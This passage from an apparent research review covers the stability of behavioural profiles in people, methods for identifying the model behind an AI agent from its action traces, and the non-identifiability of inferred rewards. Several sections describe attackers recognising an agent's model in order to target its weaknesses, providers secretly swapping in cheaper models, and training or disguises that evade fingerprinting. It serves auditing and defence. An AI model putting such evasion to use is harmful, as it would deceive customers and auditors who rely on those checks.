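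Simple counts were more stable than most of the fitted numbers. The share of times that people repeated a choice after a good result had an ICC of 0.53 in the first task and 0.62 in the second. For switching after a bad result, the ICCs were 0.48 and 0.54. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* (Witte, Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) reports the same pattern in 175 people retested after six weeks on three slot-machine tasks. The fitted numbers had ICCs from 0.11 to 0.51, while the share of trials on which people switched machines had ICCs from 0.56 to 0.69. In these tasks, a count would probably be a better label for a person than a fitted learning rate, though it doesn't explain why the person switches.

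Most of these studies measured people only twice. For *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, Neuser, Kühnel and colleagues (2023) built a game that people could play on their phones up to 31 times. Players tried to cure patients by working out which of two medicines was currently more effective, with 150 choices per run. The data covered 384 players and 9,729 runs. The ICCs ranged from 0.23 for learning from wins to 0.53 for learning from losses. Players also rated their mood and alertness before each run, and these ratings had similar ICCs, from 0.30 to 0.52. A player's learning style was therefore about as stable from run to run as their happiness or stress.

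Neuser and colleagues fitted each run separately because a clinic would often have only one session. They acknowledge that linking a player's runs would have given higher figures. Here too, players changed with practice, reacting less to single losses and choosing more consistently. Individual runs also became more typical of the player until about the seventh, so the first few runs are the worst to build a profile from.

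Averaging over many runs makes a player's profile much more reliable. The ICC for how strongly expected rewards drove a player's choices was about a third, so the variance within players was about twice the variance between them. Averaging ten runs divides the variance within players by ten and raises the ICC to about 1/(1 + 0.2) = 0.83, if the fluctuations are independent from run to run.

Stability also depends on the design of the task. Earlier studies of the key-pressing task had found very low correlations between sessions, including 0.10 for the Pavlovian bias over 6 to 18 months. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025) turned the task into a game about repairing robots and gave it to 103 people up to four times in four weeks. Players were right 85 per cent of the time in the first session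 and nearly always right after that. The robots came in sets of four, one for each combination of correct response and type of outcome, so an experienced player could work out some of the answers by elimination. Because almost everyone came close to a perfect score, there was little difference between people for a profile to capture.

The researchers then made a version with 24 robots instead of eight. Each robot appeared only 8 to 12 times, and a set no longer had to contain one of each kind. Among 110 new players, practice effects were smaller. The correlation between sessions rose from 0.40 to 0.71 for the bias towards acting when a reward was on offer, and from 0.40 to 0.85 for the rate of learning from rewards. All the correlations reported for the new version were between 0.69 and 0.98. The fitting method links each person's sessions, which probably raises all these figures, but both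 experiments used the same method, so it can't explain the improvement. Zorowitz and colleagues also recommend a warm-up session before the first real measurement, because most of the change happened after the first session.

### Telling measurement noise from real change

A low ICC can mean that the measurement is noisy or that people really change. More data from the same day reduces the noise but not the change.

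When the profile consists of counts, arithmetic can sometimes separate real change from chance variation. Suppose Ana meets 20 amber lights a week and accelerates at about half of them. If her policy never changed and each decision were independent, chance would give her weekly share a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.0125, or a standard deviation of 0.11. If the actual standard deviation is 0.15, the variance is 0.0225. The remaining 0.01 comes from real change in her policy, which has a standard deviation of 0.10. With 200 lights a week, the standard deviation of her weekly share would fall to about 0.106, but it would not fall below 0.10 however many lights she met.

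For fitted models, researchers can simulate people who never change, fit the model to their choices, and calculate the ICC. Schurr and colleagues got values near 1 for all 19 parameters, and concluded that the lower values in their real data reflected true change. In the fixed-odds task of Schaaf and colleagues, unchanging simulated people had ICCs of 0.62 for learning from gains and 0.86 for learning from losses, while both were 0.22 in real people.

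But real people, unlike simulated ones, may not follow the model exactly. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that some players may stop learning partway through and stick with one option, or switch between strategies. A model with a fixed learning rate would then give a different estimate each time, depending on when the player switched, even if the player's habits were stable. The gap between simulated and real people is therefore an upper limit on how much of the instability comes from change in the people.

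Another test compares a person's profiles from two parts of one session. If they match each other but not the profile from a session two weeks later, the person has probably changed. In the first robot experiment, agreement between the two halves of the task was as mixed as agreement between days, so some of the instability occurred within a single session.

Researchers can also check whether changes in a person's measurements follow practice or mood. Measurement noise shouldn't follow either, so a change that does must be more than noise. The evidence for practice effects is strong and consistent, but the evidence for mood effects is weaker. Schaaf and colleagues found that stressed people reacted more to losses and happy people reacted less, but only in one of their two tasks.

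In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026) had 72 people repeat a set of tasks after four weeks, then compared models to find out which model parameters had changed. The only systematic change was a slight rise in how much rewards mattered to people in a task that required physical effort. For most parameters, the correlation between the two visits was above 0.5.

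### From one task to another

Ben's weights imply he would drive up to fifteen extra minutes to save a litre of petrol. If this reflects a general attitude to time and money, he might also take a slower train to save the price of a litre. Recognising him from his train journeys would require a profile that carries over to a different kind of decision. Profiles of AI coding agents work across separate software projects, but that is a weaker requirement because the projects are new examples of the same task.

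Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave 548 people five tasks involving learning, gambling, effort and exploration. Model parameters with the same name or purpose were mostly unrelated across tasks. The exceptions were measures of how consistently people chose the option they valued more, and the strongest correlation between two of these was 0.23. A statistical model that grouped the parameters by task fitted better than one that grouped them by how they varied together across tasks, although neither fitted well.

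Noise partly explains these low correlations. When 115 participants repeated the tasks two weeks later, the average reliability was 0.43. Two measures this noisy would correlate at only about 0.43 even if they measured the same trait. But when Pike and colleagues corrected for noise with a joint fit, the strongest correlation rose only to 0.35, so the two measures shared about 12 per cent of their variance. The results for learning rates are less informative, because only two tasks measured them and one was very unreliable.

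Witte and colleagues used three tasks meant to measure the same ways of exploring. Correlations for the same strategy in different tasks ranged from −0.17 to 0.39. With simpler models, they did find two tendencies common to the tasks, one towards options with higher expected payoffs and one towards uncertain options. Both were strongly related to working memory, so what carried over between tasks may have been partly skill.

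Jaffré and colleagues compared what people said they would do with what they did. In one set of tasks, people rated and chose among written descriptions of rewards, punishments and efforts, such as climbing five flights of stairs. In another, they made a real physical effort to earn rewards. People who disliked effort more in the written tasks were not reliably more put off by it in the physical ones. The correlation between the two measures was −0.18 for effort and −0.11 for rewards, neither statistically significant. The two sets of tasks may measure different things, since the written efforts were also mental and social. But both were meant to measure how much a person minds effort, and a profile from one could not have been used to predict the profile from the other.

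## Identifying AI agents from their action traces

An AI agent is in some ways easier to profile than a person. Researchers can give it the same task hundreds of times, and it can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, so practice doesn't distort the results. But a company can replace an agent's language model overnight, and users may still see the same service under the same name.

Some companies misrepresent which model they are selling. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports an audit of unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It found that substitution of other models was widespread, and one model sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, which is much cheaper. Customers of these services cannot inspect the model, but they can observe its behavior.

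Attackers also have a reason to identify agents. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Known By Their Actions* that a website that recognised the model behind a visiting agent could show it a page targeting that model's known weaknesses. Other visitors, including anyone auditing the site with a different model, would see a normal page.

### What there is to recognise

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it, called the harness or scaffold. The harness gives the model instructions and tools, and returns the results of using those tools. Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before acting. Badertdinov and Golubev call the combination of model, harness, effort setting and text-generation settings an agent stack. One model in two harnesses counts as two stacks, but a customer checking a provider's claim cares only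 about the model.

Several studies from 2026 tried to identify the model or stack behind an agent from its actions. Lugoloobi and colleagues recorded agents browsing the web. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) used logs of agents fixing software bugs, as did Badertdinov and Golubev. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) used tasks designed to bring out differences between models.

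| Study | Evidence | Method | Candidates | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 41 features of clicks, scrolls, keys and timing | Boosted decision trees | 14 models | 7% | Macro-F1 of 73–79% |
| Oderinwale | Recurring sequences of coding actions | Trained classifier | 9 or 10 stacks | 11% | 85.7% correct |
| Badertdinov and Golubev | 8 measures of workflow | Nearest profile | 111 stacks | 0.9% | 85.1% correct |
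| Badertdinov and Golubev | 12 measures, same tasks for all | Nearest profile | 16 stacks | 6.25% | 90.3% correct |
| Wang and colleagues | 272 features of six test runs | Distance to reference runs | 24 models | 4% | 91.4–98.9% correct |
| Zhao and colleagues | Tool errors and the order of repairs | Markov chain | 6 models | 17% | 96.0% correct |

The figures are not a ranking, because the studies differ in how much they observed and in how similar the candidates were.

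### Browser agents

Lugoloobi and colleagues gave 14 models the same questions to answer on Wikipedia and the same shopping tasks on Amazon. A small script in each page recorded every click, scroll and key press, and when it happened. Any website owner could run such a script, and the agent would see no sign of it. The features of each agent's behavior included the delay before its first action, how far it scrolled and the share of its clicks that were on links.

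The paper's headline score of up to 96 per cent is the F1 for the most recognisable model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. The lowest score for any model was 45 per cent. On average across the four sets of tasks, macro-F1 rose from 27 per cent after ten recorded events to 56 per cent after 50 and 72 per cent after 100, close to the 75 per cent for a complete visit.

The most useful features measured timing, such as how much the pauses between actions varied. Pauses depend partly on the computers running the model, so the researchers ran three models with two serving programs. When they trained the classifier on one program and tested it on the other, macro-F1 was 83–84 per cent, compared with 94–97 per cent when they trained it on both. Without timing features, macro-F1 was still 70–73 per cent, about twice the chance level for three models, so the models evidently also choose different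 actions. The researchers did not vary the hardware, so we don't know how useful the timing features would be in another data centre.

They also checked whether the classifier was just sorting models by skill. Across the 14 models, the correlation between accuracy on one set of questions and ease of identification was only 0.14. This is a weak test, because a classifier that relied on skill would most easily identify the best and worst models, and a simple correlation would miss that pattern. UI-TARS, a small model that answered only 3 per cent of the questions correctly, was among the easiest to recognise. However, the two models that were easiest to recognise had middling accuracy, so skill can't be the whole explanation.

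The profiles did not carry over well to other tasks. A classifier trained on one set of Wikipedia questions had a macro-F1 of 41–50 per cent on the other set, and one trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the reverse, had 26–30 per cent. The F1 for identifying Qwen3.5-27B was above 90 per cent when the classifier was trained and tested on the same set of Wikipedia questions, but below 2 per cent when it was trained on the other set. Training on both sets restored macro-F1 to 77–81 per cent. A website owner could therefore identify agents well by collecting varied examples on that site, without finding a habit that a model shows everywhere.

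### Coding agents

Oderinwale described each run as a sequence of basic actions, such as searching the project, reading a file, editing, testing and submitting. Oderinwale then found recurring patterns using byte-pair encoding, a compression method that merges the most common pair of neighbouring actions into a single unit and repeats this with the new units. If "edit, test" is the most common pair, it becomes one unit, and two of those in a row may later become another. Oderinwale stopped at 192 units and trained a classifier to recognise agents from them.

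The paper lists ten agents, but its chance level of 11.1 per cent implies nine candidates. Accuracy changed by less than a percentage point when all the runs on any one task were kept together in either the training or the test data, so the classifier was not relying on memorised tasks. Three agents were easy to identify because they used harnesses that prescribe much of the work. One of these, Agentless, went through the same steps every time. Among agents whose model chose the steps, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were the hardest to tell apart.

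Badertdinov and Golubev's larger study largely avoids this problem. They analysed 143,209 runs by 117 models, and 107 of the 111 stacks in their main test used the same harness. Accuracy among those 107 was 85.5 per cent, so the profile must mostly be separating models. It has eight numbers:

- how much of its work the agent spends on exploring the project, on reading files, on changing program files and on running tests (four numbers)
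- how varied its actions are
- how often it switches from one kind of action to another
- how often it reviews its changes after the last edit
- how often it stops without a passing test after the last edit

The eight numbers in the profile leave out success, the number of actions and the names of tools. The last four numbers alone identified 56.8 per cent of stacks, slightly fewer than the first four did. All eight together did much better, so the two halves of the profile contain different information.

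The uneven mix of tasks that Badertdinov and Golubev warn about may have made models easier to match here. A model that mostly received bugs that were hard to locate would search a lot in both halves of the data, and its two profiles would match because of its tasks. Their test of 16 stacks on identical tasks rules out this explanation. Those tasks covered five programming languages, and the researchers built each reference profile from two or three of the languages and each query from the rest. Accuracy was 56.3 per cent for the worst combination of languages but far higher on average. An investigator with one unlabelled log would find this test hard to repeat, because adjusting for each task's average requires running the candidates on the same tasks.

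Both tests depend on correctly labelling what the agent did. A single typed command can search, edit or test, so Badertdinov and Golubev wrote a parser, a program that sorts commands into ten kinds of action by fixed rules. To audit it, they had six language models label 500 actions and accepted a label as correct when at least five models agreed. The parser matched 82.4 per cent of the accepted labels for the main kind of action, but only 68.8 per cent for the type of change to a file. No humans labelled the actions, so the audit would miss any mistakes the models shared with the parser.

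Parser errors probably make it harder to describe an agent accurately than to identify it. If the parser always mislabels the editing method a model uses most, the profile will misdescribe that model, but the same error will appear in both the reference and the query, so the two can still match.

### Separating habits from chance

An agent rarely does the same task in exactly the same way twice. To find out whether differences between stacks were larger than this variation, Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of stacks on six measures of workflow, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of tests. The two stacks in each pair had the same harness, different models, and success rates within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks.

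With six measures, a few will differ by luck, so the researchers ran a split-half test, which compares a stack with itself. They randomly divided four runs of each task by the same stack into two halves and compared the halves as if they came from different agents. They did this 100 times. The table shows how often the differences were statistically significant.

| Measures that differed | Two halves of one stack | Two stacks with equal success |
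|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least 3 | 0.8% | 96.7% |

Six independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶), so the 30.5 per cent in the table is unsurprising. A difference on one measure is therefore weak evidence that two logs come from different agents, but differences on three measures are strong evidence.

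The test shows that the differences are real, but not that they are large. The comparisons between stacks could detect smaller differences because they generally used five runs per task, while each half had only two. Equal success rates also don't mean that two agents solved the same tasks. As illustrations, the researchers picked three bugs that both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had fixed in all five attempts. Claude averaged 62 to 70 actions per attempt, and GPT averaged 12 to 20.

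*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) makes a similar comparison of success rather than workflow. On a set of hard tasks, changing the harness changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same agent with nothing changed. Without the reruns, a researcher could easily have credited the harness with differences that were mostly due to chance.

### Tasks designed to reveal the model

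A customer checking a provider chooses the tasks, so they can test the agent as well as watch it. LIDAR, a method from Wang, Xie and colleagues, uses three small programming tasks, each in two versions.

1. The agent fixes a bug. In the second version, the instructions also tell it to run the tests before finishing.
2. The agent runs the tests, fixes a bug and confirms that the tests pass. In the second version, the first test run fails with a temporary error.
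3. The agent changes a function according to a written specification. In the second version, one of the supplied tests contradicts the specification.

The six runs, each started in a new session, make up one sample. Most of the 272 features describe particular runs, such as whether the agent looked for the cause of the temporary error or just tried again. The rest are averages and standard deviations across the six runs. The researchers keep the results of both versions as well as the difference between them, because an agent that always runs the tests and one that never does would both show a difference of zero.

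To identify the model, they compare a sample x with reference samples, using the squared distance

d² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m),

where m is a point representing a reference sample, moved most of the way towards its model's average, and Σ describes how the features vary, and vary together, across repeated runs of the same model. Features that fluctuate a lot therefore count for less. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a gap of 5 adds 0.25 to d² for the first and 25 for the second.

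With 15 reference samples per model, LIDAR was 91.4 per cent accurate in the OpenCode harness and 98.9 per cent in OpenHands. The researchers developed the method on those two harnesses. In a third, with new reference samples but the same features and settings, it was 96.3 per cent accurate. The best of three older methods, which identify models from their written answers, reached 67–81 per cent in the same harnesses. On the two development harnesses, removing the task with the contradictory test reduced LIDAR's accuracy the most, by about seven percentage points.

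AgentTrace looks for mistakes instead. It asks the agent to pass an awkward piece of text, perhaps containing an invisible character, to a tool that accepts only a strict format. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, and they don't all divide it in the same places, which affects what they garble. The tool returns an error, the model tries again, and the method records the order of its repairs. For a first outcome E followed by repairs r₁, r₂ and so on, each candidate model has a probability

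P(E) × P(r₁ | E) × P(r₂ | r₁, E) × …,

estimated from earlier runs. The method adds up the logarithms over many pieces of text, with an adjustment for long sequences, and picks the model with the highest total.

Zhao and colleagues identified the correct model 66.8 per cent of the time using only the first outcome. Four of the six models formed two pairs that divide text identically, and the first outcome distinguished the models within each pair no better than chance. Counting the repairs without regard to order raised accuracy to 77.0 per cent, and including their order raised it to 96.0 per cent. For example, after the same initial error, the smaller Llama 3 model often cut the text short and failed again, while the larger one more often rewrote the character correctly. Ten pieces of text were enough for 92.8 per cent accuracy.

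These results may not apply to current agents. The six candidates were old models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and all used the same harness. The method also relies on the model making mistakes, so a harness that cleaned up text before passing it to the tool could hide much of the evidence.

### Model, harness or effort setting

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether their classifier was recognising the model or its harness. They ran six models in two browser harnesses, one that shows the model only screenshots and another that also gives it the text of the page. When they trained and tested the classifier on the same harness, macro-F1 was 80–83 per cent. When they trained it on one harness and tested it on the other, macro-F1 fell to 10–21 per cent, about what guessing would give, because the classifier had learned how each model behaves in a particular harness. Training on both brought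 macro-F1 back to 74–81 per cent.

Some studies try to identify the agent product, so the harness is a legitimate clue. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) distinguished six web agents from one another, from people and from traditional web crawlers without error. Three of the six ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the method must have separated those three by their software. Its features include how a program sets up its connection to the website, which reflects the agent's software rather than its behaviour. *FP-Agent* (2026) also uses browser features, together with behaviour, to distinguish seven browsing agents.

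*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) identified which of five coding products had written each of 33,580 proposed changes to public software projects. OpenAI's Codex had written 65 per cent of them, so the F1 weighted by the number of changes (96 per cent) was much higher than the macro-F1 (84 per cent). Nearly all the useful evidence came from how the agents described their changes rather than from the code. Removing product names, links and standard templates lowered the weighted F1 by less than three points. The agents were therefore identified more by how they write than by how they act, and a harness's instructions may well shape that writing.

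*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026), an earlier study of the same changes, reported an F1 of 97.2 per cent and found that Codex stood out for its multi-line messages. The later study warns that automatic credit lines can distort such features by making a message longer without reflecting any choice by the agent.

Harnesses also affect how agents fail. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested three harnesses with two models on 50 tasks and found that each harness had its own pattern of failures, which appeared with both models.

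Oderinwale compared the size of such effects using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p and q are two agents' shares of each unit of action, and H is entropy measured in bits, the divergence is

JSD(p, q) = H(½(p + q)) − ½H(p) − ½H(q).

Divergence is 0 for identical agents and 1 for agents with no units in common. The same model in two harnesses had a divergence of 0.533, about the same as the 0.518 between different generations of one model family. But only one model in the table of agents ran in two harnesses, and one of those harnesses was the rigid Agentless, so this is probably an extreme case.

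A profile based on kinds of action should change less between harnesses than one based on exact commands. In Badertdinov and Golubev's generic harness, Claude Opus 4.8 used a command that prints selected lines for 61 per cent of its file reading. In Claude Code, which has its own tool for reading files, it used such a command for only 3 per cent. But reading made up about a quarter of its actions in both harnesses. Badertdinov and Golubev did not test whether a model's profile in one harness could be matched to its profile in another.

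The effort setting also had large effects, so a change of setting could easily be mistaken for a change of model. Raising Claude Opus 4.8 from the lowest to the highest setting in the comparison, with the same harness, increased its average number of actions from 31 to 54. More than half of the increase was exploring and reading. The share of runs in which it reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 13 to 67 per cent, and one of the eight numbers in the profile measures this habit. For GPT-5.5, moving from medium to the highest effort increased the number of actions from 24 to 43, whereas GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 took almost exactly the same number at medium effort.

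A customer can avoid much of this confusion by running the harness locally, as Wang, Xie and colleagues do. They keep its configuration fixed, collect separate references for each harness, and send only the model's part of the work to the provider. They have not tested the method on a complete agent whose harness is hidden.

### Unknown models and updates

LIDAR can also reject a sample that matches none of its references. To test this, the researchers gave it references for 16 models, used four others to tune the rejection rule, and kept another four as unknown models for the final test. It accepted and correctly named 71–76 per cent of samples from known models, and wrongly accepted 12–15 per cent of those from unknown ones.

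These rates are too low for a single test to justify an accusation. Suppose five of 100 providers have substituted another model. Even at the 76 per cent rate, about 23 of the 95 honest providers would fail the test, compared with at most five dishonest ones. Repeating the test would help if the errors were random, but less if LIDAR consistently made errors on certain models.

A model that is easy to identify after a classifier has trained on it can still be hard to detect as unknown when the classifier hasn't. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each of their 14 models out of training in turn and tried to detect it as unknown. Most AUCs were above 0.60, but Seed-2.0-Lite, usually the easiest model to identify, scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four sets of tasks. An AUC below 0.5 means the classifier tended to treat its visits as more familiar than visits by models it had trained on.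 Ghaleb's system did better with unseen coding products, at 0.84, and could add a new product from ten labelled examples.

A reference can also go out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 used the line-printing command for 7 per cent of its file reading, and the next version, 4.7, used it for 59 per cent. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that routine updates and changes in how a company runs a model alter its behaviour. A method precise enough to distinguish GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.3, as LIDAR is meant to do, will also detect legitimate updates, so the customer needs to know whether the provider announced one. Dishonest providers can switch models at any time, so *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends repeating short checks every day or every few thousand requests.

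### Imitation

One model can acquire another's habits without anyone intending to deceive. In Oderinwale's study, SWE-agent-LM-32B had been trained on recorded runs by Claude 3.7. The divergence between the two models was 0.250, the lowest of any pair and about half the typical figure. A provider could also make one model imitate another deliberately. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes how a provider can train a weaker model to match a stronger model's fingerprint in written answers, while keeping the weaker model useful for ordinary work.

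None of these studies tested whether that kind of training would also defeat a fingerprint based on actions. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried simpler disguises on six models, by telling the model to hide its name and by reformatting its final answer. LIDAR's accuracy stayed at 100 per cent in one harness and fell from 97.2 to 91.7 per cent at worst in another. They leave imitation through training, and services that mix several models, to future work.

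Disguising an agent's behaviour can protect its user as well as a dishonest provider. Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between actions and, in a separate test, told the models to follow a standard browsing procedure. Both changes reduced the existing classifier's performance, but retraining it on examples of the changed behaviour largely restored it. With the standard procedure, macro-F1 for telling four models apart fell from 92 to 44 per cent, then rose to 96 per cent after retraining, so the models still followed the same instructions in recognisably different ways.

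A match is therefore evidence about which model is running, but weaker evidence than a cryptographic proof. Publishing the test tasks lets other people repeat the check, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* points out, but it also reveals the tasks to the provider.

### Workflow and goals

Badertdinov and Golubev describe their profiles as "low-level operational signatures" and do not treat them as evidence of an agent's strategy or reasoning. On the bugs they selected, Claude Opus 5 ran more tests than GPT-5.6 Sol. The profile would look the same whether Claude Opus 5 puts more weight on correct code, was rewarded for frequent testing during training, or works in smaller steps.

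Identifying an agent's model would not be enough to infer its values either. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tries to measure agents' values, and found that changing only the harness moved the scores about as much as switching model families. GPT-5.4's score for discomfort with ambiguity, for example, rose from 4.08 to 8.48 when it ran in Codex. The same harness could also raise one model's score and lower another's, so knowing the separate effects of the model and the harness would not let us predict the score of the combination.

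## Why different preferences can produce the same behaviour

Even an observer who knew an agent's whole policy could not be sure what the agent wants. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would fix its value, and reward functions usually are not identifiable. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, but some can reverse the inferred preferences.

### Scale and constants

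Under the softmax rule, we can infer only the product of the consistency β and the weights w from someone's choices. This hardly matters if we only want to know which road they prefer, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the order of the roads unchanged. It matters more when we compare people. Ben and a neighbour might both have weights of −1 per minute and −15 per litre, but if β is 1 for Ben and 0.2 for the neighbour, a fit that sets β to 1 for everyone will give the neighbour weights of −0.2 and −3, so the neighbour will seem to care less than Ben about time and fuel.

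*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route and activity choice, notes that adding a constant to every reward is also harmless only when the length of an episode is controlled. Ana's motorway trip takes 20 minutes and scores −30, and the back road takes 26 minutes and scores −33. If we add 2 points for every minute of driving, the scores become 10 and 19, and she should take the back road instead.

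### Reward shaping

A less obvious change, called potential-based shaping, leaves behaviour the same even when trips differ in length. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Suppose Ana is on holiday and can stay at home, for a reward of 0, or drive to a lake and come back the next day. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0 at home and 10 at the lake.

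| Step | First reward | Shaping term | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to lake | −2 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 7 |
| Lake to home | 4 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −6 |
| Discounted total | −2 + 0.9 × 4 = 1.6 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 | 7 − 0.9 × 6 = 1.6 |

Under the first reward, Ana dislikes the drive out and enjoys the second day. Under the second, she loves setting out and hates the second day. The trip is worth 1.6 under both, so she would go in either case. A longer stay would not distinguish the two rewards either. With an extra day at the lake, the shaping terms are 9, −1 and −10, and their discounted total is 9 − 0.9 − 8.1 = 0.

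The terms cancel because each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term approaches zero as n grows, and the second depends only on where the agent started, so it is the same for every policy.

Watching a less consistent agent, such as one with a softmax policy, doesn't remove the ambiguity from shaping, however much data the observer has. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a softmax policy depends only on the differences between the long-run scores of the actions in a state. Shaping changes all of those scores by the same amount, so the policy stays the same. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity for softmax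 agents if the reward depends on the state and action and the observer knows the discount factor and how the environment works.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward compatible with a softmax policy. The simplest is the logarithm of the agent's own action probabilities. If Ana takes the motorway 90 per cent of the time and the back road 10 per cent, the rewards are ln 0.9 = −0.105 and ln 0.1 = −2.303. These rewards reproduce her choices perfectly, but as an account of her preferences they only restate how often she takes each route.

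A short list of features often hides this problem. A model with weights only for time and fuel cannot represent a bonus for reaching the lake, so the fit returns a single answer. The observer has excluded other rewards by assumption, which may be reasonable, but those rewards are still consistent with the log.

### Chance outcomes and places the agent never goes

Rewards can also depend on luck. Suppose the motorway is jammed on 20 per cent of days, Ana can't tell in advance, and the back road is always worth −25 to her. The table shows three rewards for taking the motorway.

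| Attitude to jams | Clear day | Jam | Average, 20% jams | Average, 40% jams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hates them | −20 | −40 | −24 | −28 |
| Indifferent | −24 | −24 | −24 | −24 |
| Enjoys them | −30 | 0 | −24 | −18 |

With jams on 20 per cent of days, all three reward functions make the motorway worth −24, so no record of Ana's choices can distinguish them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call changing one such reward function into another S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states without affecting the average. If jams become twice as common, a driver who hates them should switch to the back road and the other two should not.

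The reward is even less certain in situations the agent never reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that softmax behaviour in one fixed environment determines the reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes in situations the agent reaches with probability zero. Real logs leave out many more situations, because they end before the agent has done everything it might do.

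In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) show how an algorithm can misread such gaps. They simulated two travellers on a 6 by 6 grid, one who liked grass and one who liked rocks, and recorded ten trips by each. Neither could enter the water. The algorithm had to infer the travellers' preferences and which squares were forbidden. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also several ordinary squares that neither traveller had happened to visit. Similarly, if Ben never drives through the town centre, an algorithm could conclude that he isn't allowed to, when he just has no interest in going there.

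### What an observer can learn at best

Skalse and Abate work out exactly how much ambiguity remains for three standard models of an agent, assuming the observer knows the whole policy and how the environment works.

- An optimal agent takes only actions with the highest long-run value.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent applies the softmax rule to those values, like a driver who scores each exit by the best route that follows it.
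- A maximum-entropy agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. On a road map without chance events, this is the model that treats each complete route as one option.

For the second and third models, Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither change affects the ranking of policies in that environment. The observer can therefore learn the agent's complete ranking of policies, even though many reward functions produce the same ranking.

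An agent that always acts optimally reveals less about its preferences than one that sometimes makes mistakes, because any reward that makes the same actions best in every state will fit its behaviour, however it ranks the other actions. If Ben always takes the back road, we learn that he likes it best, but not whether he would prefer the motorway or the town centre if the back road closed. If he occasionally took the other two, we could use the softmax model to infer his second choice from how often he took each, provided that the model correctly describes how he makes mistakes.

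These guarantees may not hold when the environment changes. The table of jams shows how three rewards that agree in one environment can disagree in another. A tiny change in the discount factor can also make rewards disagree. Suppose the lake in the earlier trip example has a potential of 1,000. The rewards become 898 for going and −996 for returning, and with γ = 0.9 the trip is still worth 898 − 896.4 = 1.6. If γ rises to 0.91, the trip is worth 1.64 under the first reward in the table but −8.36 under the new one, so Ana would go under the first and stay at home under the new one.

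Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change in how actions lead to outcomes, and after any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. Whatever the agent did in the old environment, the rewards that fit its behaviour include some that rank policies in almost opposite orders in the new one. This is a worst-case result. A method that penalises large rewards would never output 898 and −996, but the penalty is part of the method and isn't inferred from Ana's behaviour.

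### Comparing rewards fairly

To compare what two agents want, an observer needs to ignore differences in their rewards that don't affect their choices. The ordinary distance between lists of rewards doesn't do this. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing any preference, and a tiny reward is close to its negative even though they represent opposite preferences. *STARC* (standardised reward comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of measures, calculated in three steps, that avoids both problems.

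1. Remove shaping and S′-redistribution. One way is to choose any reference policy and replace the reward for each action with c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s), where V is the long-run value of following the reference policy. The result is how much better or worse the agent does by taking that action once and then returning to the reference policy.
2. Remove scale by dividing the list of results by its length.
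3. Measure the distance between the two lists. Half the Euclidean distance gives a number from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (opposite rankings).

In the lake example, with staying at home as the reference, the first step gives 1.6 for driving to the lake and 0 for everything else under both rewards in the table. The distance between the two rewards is therefore 0.

Ana's and Ben's weights, (−1, −5) and (−1, −15), have a cosine similarity of 0.99, which suggests that they want nearly the same thing. Suppose they both face their usual junction (where the slower road takes six minutes longer and saves 0.6 litres) and the one near the new office (four minutes longer, saving 0.5 litres). The choice at one junction doesn't affect the other. The reference policy is always to take the faster road.

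| | First junction | Second junction | After removing scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's score for the economical road | −3.0 | −1.5 | (−0.89, −0.45) |
| Ben's score for the economical road | 3.0 | 3.5 | (0.65, 0.76) |

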